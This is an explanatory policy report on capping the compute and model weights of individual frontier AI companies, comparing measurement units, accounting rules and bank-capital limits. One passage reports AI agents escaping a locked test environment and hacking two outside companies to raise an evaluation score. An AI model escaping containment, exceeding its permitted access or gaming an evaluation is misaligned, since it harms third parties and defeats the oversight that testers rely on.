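# Firm-specific caps on frontier AI compute and model weights: measurement, valuation, enforcement and comparison with capital-based limits

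## What a firm-specific cap is and why it is being discussed

A firm-specific cap limits the computing power or trained models that one named artificial intelligence company may hold or use. Such caps would apply to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. For example, company A might be allowed to run 400,000 AI chips and company B 250,000, with each number written into an order or agreement that binds only that company.

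The scheme combines existing ideas that nobody seems to have joined in one published proposal. AI policy researchers have proposed limits on the supply of chips and on what companies do with them, and bank regulators have long tied risky activity to the size of a firm's own funds.

### The basic terms

In AI, "compute" means both the chips that train, test and run models and the work those chips do. The work is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be its speed. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need under twelve days. A limit on chips held therefore restricts something different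 from a limit on operations performed, because a company with few chips can still do a lot of computing given enough time.

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

Running a finished model is called inference. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gets so many requests that, according to the same law journal article, the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Serving requests from outside customers is called external inference. Companies also run their models internally to write code and conduct experiments. Inference compute also adds to a model's capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes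 large gains on mathematics and software tasks from letting models use more compute to work through intermediate steps before answering.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires much of the old one's ability. This requires no copy of the old model's weights, so restricting who holds them may not be enough to contain that ability. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributes much of China's progress in AI to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

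### Caps and thresholds

Most compute rules so far have been thresholds, which trigger duties when a developer crosses them. The clearest example is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, unless shown otherwise. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. But Article 51 does not stop a developer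 that meets its duties from training a model with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

Exceeding a cap is itself a breach. The literature uses terms more loosely. Some tiered proposals, for instance, include a higher "threshold" beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model, apart from narrow exceptions. That upper tier is a cap, though it applies to a model rather than a company.

The EU counts compute model by model, so a company could train ten unrelated models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, spending nine times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in total, without any of the models crossing it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold with a since-revoked US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the UK's looser benchmarks, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference. A cap on all the chips a company holds would cover both training and inference, however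 the company split its chips between them.

An outdated number also does more harm in a cap than in a regulatory threshold. Writing in April, Bertuzzi (2026) pointed out in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that the EU threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission is now reviewing it. While an outdated threshold mostly imposes duties on models that no longer cause much concern, an outdated cap could block a company from harmless work, or stop restraining it at all if better algorithms let it do more with the same chips.

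### One rule for everyone, or one number per company

A firm-specific commitment has terms fixed for one named company, which owes the commitment to a regulator, a court or a contract partner. A general rule, such as a ban on any developer holding more than 500,000 chips, binds every company it covers.

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the total supply of compute rather than individual companies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a "compute quota", a legal limit on how much AI compute chipmakers may produce each year. They expect it to raise prices, hurt users who already struggle to afford compute and discourage investment in new chip factories. They also note that a quota by itself gives a government no say over who gets the chips, though some buyers may drop out as prices rise. A firm-specific cap would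 let a government influence how chips are distributed among companies.

AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage of compute-based slowdowns that they apply to all frontier companies equally, so officials can't use them to punish a company they dislike. Caps set separately for each company lose that protection. The argument for firm-specific caps is that companies differ. If one developer uses most of its compute to serve customers and another uses most of it for research, the same ceiling could cripple the first one's business without affecting the second one's research. Which consideration matters more probably depends on how much one trusts whoever sets the caps.

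A general rule can still give each company a different number, provided the rule is a formula. This is how banking does it.

### The comparison with bank capital

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with money it owes, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. If a bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital loses $2 billion on bad loans, its capital falls to $6 billion and its depositors lose nothing. A regulator can therefore limit the bank's lending to any one borrower to, say, 25 percent of its capital, or $2 billion in this example, and be fairly sure that no single default will make the bank insolvent. The calculation is easy because the loan and the capital are both sums of money on the same books.

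The same kind of limit on an AI company's risky assets, to no more than x percent of its capital, looks feasible for chips but much harder for model weights. Sastry and colleagues note that chips can be counted and their performance measured. Companies also buy and rent chips all the time, so there are prices to work from. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and the same paper's comparison of the inputs and outputs of AI training rates it low on both detectability and quantifiability, while compute rates high on both.

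A frontier model's weights also have no quoted price, because developers generally sell access to the model and keep the file to themselves. Some developers publish weights for free, but a price of zero doesn't reflect what the model cost to make or what damage it could do. A cap in chips or FLOP avoids this problem because it needs no dollar figure. The lack of a meaningful price becomes a problem if the cap is tied to capital, or if chips and weights are put under a single limit.

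### Why the question is live

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need a way to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international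 effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

An early version of the page listed 1,171 names. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter's signatories want the means to slow down in case they need them. Some coverage, including *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), presented the letter as a call to slow down, which is more than they asked for. The signatories agree on little beyond this request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* quotes personal comments that some of them attached. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools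 should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued supportive statements.

The letter names no particular tool, so a firm-specific cap is only one candidate. It is appealing as a response to the competitive problem the signatories describe, because a company willing to slow down if its rivals did could accept a limit on its own compute once they had accepted theirs. The cap loses most of this appeal if important rivals are not covered.

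The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has since examined the letter's argument piece by piece. It found real but incomplete support for the claim that full automation is close. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, has been doubling about every seven months. It is less clear that partial automation is already speeding up AI progress overall. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its recent Mythos models follow a steeper trend, but the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of August 2026. IFP had to rely more on qualitative argument to assess the risks and whether pacing is a good answer to them.

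IFP also complained that "pacing" is vague, and defined the option to pace as the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, policymakers would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of those activities. Those resources would go to either spreading existing AI more widely, through inference and new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. Progress under this arrangement could still be much faster than it is today.

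AI Futures Project understands the word differently, as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are created. The measures it would prefer to start with include minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for safety research.

The kind of cap that makes sense depends on the definition. A cap on all the chips a company holds would limit external inference as well as research, and IFP wants external inference to grow. A cap on the compute used for automated research would fit IFP's definition better, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. None of IFP's 23 recommendations is a cap on a company's compute or weights. Its criteria for good policy include not putting more cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage and not creating a regulatory apparatus that invites misuse. A firm-specific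 cap would have to meet both, and the second looks difficult to meet.

### What a working cap has to settle

Anyone drafting such a cap would have to answer a series of questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

- What should the regulator count: chips, operations, or some measure that adjusts for better hardware and better algorithms?
- Can a cap cover model weights at all, when copies are nearly free and distillation can pass on a model's abilities without the file?
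- If the cap needs a sum of money, where does the figure come from for assets that have no market price?
- How high should each company's number be, and who gets to change it?
- What legal instrument can bind one company and leave its neighbour alone?
- How would anyone notice a breach, and what penalty would outweigh the gain from cheating?
- Would the cap reduce risk, or would it mainly slow useful work and hand an advantage to companies without one?
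- Does tying the limit to a company's capital, as bank regulators do, work any better than a plain number of chips?

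## Measuring a company's compute

A regulator could define a cap using any of five measures: chips held, operations in one training run, operations per year, the share of compute that goes to research, or electrical power. The best measure for a whole company is probably the number of chips it can use, converted to a common unit, because buying, renting and installing chips all leave records. However, this count doesn't separate compute used to serve customers from compute used for research.

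### Chips held

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple headcount. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes cancels the speed it gains from working with shorter, less precise numbers. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its score, counted in trillions, is about 15,800 in both cases (989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8).

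Officials have mostly applied TPP chip by chip. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes one control threshold of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score. But TPP can also be added up across a fleet. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for supplying chips to data centres that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750.

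Compute is easier to picture in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53. A company capped at 400,000 H100-equivalents could run about 158,000 GB200s or 609,000 Trainium2s.

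Both measures use the speed on the data sheet, which is only part of what makes a chip useful. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, so it does more work on jobs where the processor would otherwise wait for data. The export rule described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* already accounts for this by setting separate limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that general-purpose processors can exceed the export thresholds too, so a company-wide total also needs a list of which processors count.

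A chip count measures what a company could do at short notice, such as turning its whole fleet over to automated research, so it should include idle chips that the company can switch on. It is less clear whether to count chips that haven't been installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation, so a cap on chips "held" could restrict a company months before the chips are running. Counting only installed chips avoids this but would let a company stockpile uninstalled ones.

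### Operations in one training run

Developers already have to estimate this figure in the European Union, where the European Commission (2025) set out two methods in guidelines on general-purpose models. The first works from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose time moving data through memory and waiting for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent.

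Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirty times the EU's threshold. The total would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 percent utilisation and about 4.6 × 10^26 at 60 percent. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

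The second method works from the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 51 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 5.1 × 10^13 operations, which is again about 3.1 × 10^26.

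The two methods can be checked against each other because one relies on chip logs and the other on design documents. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

The Commission lets developers choose a method, provided the result is accurate to within 30 percent. That tolerance is fine for a threshold because, as Erben and colleagues point out, even a doubling matters little when thresholds move by factors of ten. A cap requires more accuracy, because a company that reported 3 × 10^26 against a cap of the same size might, within the permitted error, have used 3.9 × 10^26. The cap is presumably meant to prevent a 30 percent overrun.

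Operations per run track the risk that one very large run will produce a much more capable model, but they are a poor guide to a company's research as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Operations per run also don't account for better data and better designs. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models while training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

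A cap per run would also need a rule for when further training counts as a new run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a cap used a similar threshold without adding up the increments, a company could repeatedly extend a finished model by a quarter of its original compute without starting a new run.

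### Operations per year

Counting all the operations a company's chips perform in a year removes the incentive to split training runs, and it also covers experiments and inference. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations in a year, enough for 70 training runs like the one above.

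An annual limit tracks the total volume of AI work, including the number of copies of a model that can run at once, but it doesn't restrict when the work happens. A company with enough chips could save its allowance for one intense month of research, which matters if the worry is a sudden jump in capability. Shorter accounting periods would help prevent this.

The records are a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues would want utilisation logs covering the whole of a single training run, and an annual total needs logs for every job the company runs. They add that current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately when several share a chip. A chip count still gives an upper limit on annual compute, because no fleet can exceed its peak speed multiplied by the hours in a year.

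Number formats also affect the choice. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same chips, but its TPP doesn't change. The extra operations therefore don't count toward a chip cap, but they do count toward a cap on operations if the regulator follows the Commission and counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Equal counting looks reasonable, because Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. It may not suit more radical designs, however. Experimental models with 1-bit parameters replace most multiplications with simple additions, which could reduce the 6 in the training formula to as little as 0.16, by the same study's energy-based estimate.

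### The share that goes to research

Research compute is the natural thing to limit for anyone worried about AI automating AI research. According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Other companies may lean further towards research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

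A cap on the percentage of a company's compute used for research would be weak because fleets grow so fast. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If the company had used half of it for research throughout, its research compute would have risen from 193,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents. A useful cap would have to be an amount, such as 300,000 H100-equivalents for research, and enforcing it would require measuring both the fleet and how the company divides it.

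The split of compute among different uses is recorded mainly in the company's own job schedules and cost accounts, where the company chooses the labels. The split can also change quickly. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job is training or inference, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research, and genuine safety research sometimes makes models more capable. The records are therefore least trustworthy for research compute, the category that tracks the risk of runaway automation most closely.

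### Electrical power

Power use is relatively easy to observe because utilities meter it and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments are also starting to collect the data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. OpenAI has published its own power figures of roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

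Converting gigawatts into compute requires several assumptions. Epoch AI allows about 1,450 watts for an H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and about 2,090 watts for a GB200. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the compute of 1.2 million H100s. This is why OpenAI's power use rose less than tenfold over those two years while its estimated compute rose about seventeenfold. A fixed cap on power would allow more compute with every new generation of chips.

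Power figures also depend on whether they cover the whole facility or only the computing equipment. A whole facility, including cooling, draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI thinks it is 90 percent likely that OpenAI's figures refer to the equipment. If they refer to whole facilities, the computing equipment could account for as little as 1.1 of the 1.9 gigawatts.

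Power probably works best as a check on the chip count, alongside spending. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's cloud bills that its fleet had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000. Spending and power are harder to reconcile for Anthropic, which reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, had about three-quarters as much power capacity. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including late growth and cheaper chips, which a regulator could check by demanding the contracts.

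### Whose chips they are

Epoch AI published its estimates of who uses AI chips in September 2026. They cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
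| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A firm-specific cap has to cover rented compute as well as owned chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little compute, so a cap on owned chips would hardly affect them. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and five American cloud and internet companies together own more than 70 percent. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used.

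Counting by use is also difficult when cloud companies sell access to a developer's models from their own data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do this with Anthropic's models, and Microsoft does it with OpenAI's. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, didn't pay for it and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and estimates that this choice may shift its figures by 10 to 25 percent, but a regulator would need one rule for both companies.

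One option is to count chips towards the total of whichever company can redirect them. That suits a cap meant to restrain research, because OpenAI can't switch Microsoft's servers to its own experiments. It works much less well for a cap on the number of running copies, because the copies are of OpenAI's model no matter who controls the servers. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), part of an export framework that the US government has since rescinded, is a partial precedent. It allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, and let some buyers count chips towards the limit of the company that would operate them rather than their own.

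A cap also needs a rule for affiliates, or a company could avoid it by placing chips with a subsidiary. The November 2026 export rule traces customers to their ultimate parent, looks past intermediaries and counts linked sites together, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Applying the parent test to frontier developers would stop them from using shell companies to evade the cap, but it would also count every chip Google uses for advertising toward Google DeepMind's total. Separating those uses is hard. Epoch AI tries to leave out core business such as ad recommendations, but says the distinction isn't clean. Counting all of a joint venture's chips toward each partner would prevent splitting, but would count the same chips twice. Counting only the capacity each partner has a right to use seems fairer, if the contract is clear.

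### Where training ends and inference begins

Several of these units depend on separating training from inference, but current methods mix the two. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives scores for its attempts, and trains on the results. Making the attempts is inference, and it can use nearly all of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

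Synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, poses the same difficulty. The Commission counts the operations used to generate it, even for samples that are discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would exclude any data that could just as well train another model, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

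Serving customers can also contribute to training. If a developer answers a customer's programming question and keeps the answer and its test results as training data, the same computation serves the customer and helps improve a model. A developer's own AI agents use inference to do research when they write code and run experiments. A cloud provider that could reliably tell training jobs from inference jobs would still count this research as ordinary inference.

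Extra inference can also substitute for training. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that rules aimed at the first, largest stage of training would miss such gains. A cap on chips or on annual operations avoids the classification, which is the best reason to prefer one.

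### Seven accounting principles and a distilled model

The fullest set of rules for what to count comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They had thresholds for individual models in mind, and wanted to stop developers from making an expensive model look cheap. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs a developer spends on a model, including data generation, teacher models and abandoned versions.
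2. Leave out what others spent on resources that are openly available for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that a low figure on one doesn't excuse a high figure on the other.
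7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The scope is much wider than in the two European documents, as the table shows.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Counts only if tied to the model in training | Counts |
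| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Training a distilled model's teacher | Excluded | Excluded | Counts, unless it is an open model from someone else |
| Training purely for safety | No general exemption | Counts | Excluded, with a justification |

The choice of scope can greatly change the compute counted for a distilled model. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.1 × 10^26 operations to train, writes 1 trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on the text, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the smaller model's training, as long as the text could train other models too. The Commission would also count the operations used to generate the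 text, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24, still well below its threshold. Casper and colleagues would add the larger model's training, bringing the total to about 3.1 × 10^26, more than 500 times the lowest count.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, learned partly from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for V3, excluding the cost of developing R1.

Casper and colleagues seem to be right about model-level thresholds. But a cap on a company's annual total already counts both the teacher and the smaller model, because both ran on the company's chips, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. Adding the teacher's compute to each distilled model's would overstate the total. With ten distilled models, the sum would be 3.1 × 10^27 operations, when the company had performed about 3.3 × 10^26.

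The firm-wide total fails when the teacher model belongs to someone else. If a company buys answers from a rival's model, under the principles it would count an estimate of the compute behind those queries, here about 2 × 10^24 operations. A separate limit on cost would help a little, because invoices record the exact amount spent even when the compute has to be estimated. If the company downloads a rival's open model and runs it, it counts only the compute used to run the model. Casper and colleagues suggest closing one loophole by still counting open models that the same developer released within about the previous six months. In both cases, the company gains much of what 3.1 × 10^26 operations produced without having to report them.

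According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them, while California's law doesn't address distillation. Tracing a distilled model to its parent can show whether a law covers it, but not how much compute to count toward a company's cap.

The safety exemption is the hardest principle to carry over to a firm-wide cap. Casper and colleagues worry that counting safety work would discourage it, and a firm-wide cap would discourage it more, since chips used to test models for dangerous behaviour couldn't serve customers at the same time. But Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it often can't be separated from work that makes models more capable. An exemption would also bring back the labelling problem that a plain chip count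 avoids. Giving every company the same fixed allowance for safety work would limit how much any of them could gain by mislabelling research.

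## Limiting the model weights a company holds

A cap on chips limits how much computing a company can do, but not how many trained models it can hold. A regulator could cap the number of models, copies, or people with access, or restrict what the company does with its models. Capping the number of models is the obvious approach but probably the worst, because the total depends heavily on what counts as a model. Limiting how a company uses its newest models looks more workable, though it requires auditors who can see the company's internal work.

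### Why weights are harder to cap than chips

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in about 27 minutes. The copy is exact, and the original stays where it was. By contrast, a company that wants another 100,000 H100s has to find a seller, a building and about 145 megawatts of power.

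Developers can also easily turn one model into many. They fine-tune a model by training it a little more on narrower data, such as medical records or computer code, at a small fraction of the original training cost. They can save the result as a complete new set of weights or as a small file of changes to load on top of the old ones. They also compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to half a terabyte and usually loses only a little of its ability.

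Distillation is even harder to track. A distilled model can have a different size and design from the model whose outputs it was trained on, so comparing the two files may not show that they are related. An auditor would need the training records to find the connection.

### The US export control on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It worried that anyone holding the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards, and that further copying would be hard to stop after a leak.

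Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan or the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States could also store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule added no restrictions on foreign customers who used a model over the internet.

Its counting method is the most useful part for anyone designing a cap. Training compute included fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a controlled model was controlled too. Distilled models had a separate test. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Variants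 of one model counted as a single source, so a developer couldn't stay under 10 percent by generating the data with several fine-tuned versions, but could by using several unrelated models.

The rule never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only started rescinding it. The whole framework, including its chip provisions, was still legally in effect. In February 2026 the bureau had sent the White House a final rule rescinding parts of the framework, but it withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*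 (2026).

The rule controlled where weights went, so even with full enforcement an American company could have kept any number of models at home. The government has since used export law to control who may use a model as well. On 12 June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or providing them to any foreign person. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. Commerce later withdrew the controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to models and access unprecedented. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as exporting anything.

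### What a limit could count

Alder, a hypothetical developer, has the trillion-parameter base model from the earlier example, which took 3.1 × 10^26 operations to train. It has fine-tuned this model into five versions: a chatbot, a coding assistant, a medical model, a customer-service model and a research model that only its staff use. It has also distilled the base model into the small model from the same example.

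Alder stores all its model weights at its training site and a backup site. It also stores the four commercial versions and the small model at three data centres that serve customers, and runs 100 copies of each at every centre. It runs 100 copies of the research model at the training site. Forty engineers and 12 automated software accounts can copy the weights, and 3,000 other employees can send prompts to the research model.

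| What the limit counts | Alder's total | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training runs | 1 or 2 | Whether the distilled model belongs to its parent |
| Separate sets of weights | 7 | Compressing each one makes 14 |
| Models above 10^26 operations | 6 or 7 | Whether the base model's training counts towards the distilled model |
| Models above a capability line | 2 to 7 | Whether the line covers what a model could do after modification |
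| Stored copies | 29 | Including running copies makes 1,629 |
| Storage sites | 5 | Opening another data centre |
| People and accounts with access | 52 | Including staff who can only send prompts makes 3,052 |
| Models used for AI research | 1 or 2 | Whether writing code for experiments counts |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines a model as the set of weights behind a particular mathematical function. Fine-tuning produces a different function, so this definition seems to lead to the count of seven. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the bill is a discussion draft that would make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, so the definition wasn't written for a cap. Using it in one would penalise Alder for compressing a model, which adds no new ability. Counting original training runs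 avoids this but lets Alder make unlimited specialised versions, including one that is much better at hacking.

With a line at 10^26 operations, the count depends on how the distilled model's compute is measured. Training it and generating the text it learned from took 2.6 × 10^24 operations, far below the line. The Diffusion Rule would have added the base model's training and put it above. The count also depends on the definition if the line is based on capability, though that looks more direct. Suppose that only the coding and research models pass a hacking test as they stand, which makes the total two. The base model and the other versions share nearly all of their weights with those two, and a few days of fine-tuning might bring them up to the same level. A definition that covers what a model could do after modification would therefore catch at least six.

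A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and divided it among models of different sizes in line with past patterns. About 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two had exceeded 10^26. The paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold. These figures exclude modified versions. A limit of three models above 10^26 per company would therefore become tighter as ordinary products crossed the threshold.

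A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of new models each year than a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 new models a year to exceed such a threshold. But other companies could then change a firm's total. If a rival trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and Alder's total would drop to zero without Alder deleting anything.

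A more basic objection to capping the number of models is that the company chooses which ones to give up. If Alder had to go from seven models to five, it would probably drop the medical and customer-service models and keep the research model.

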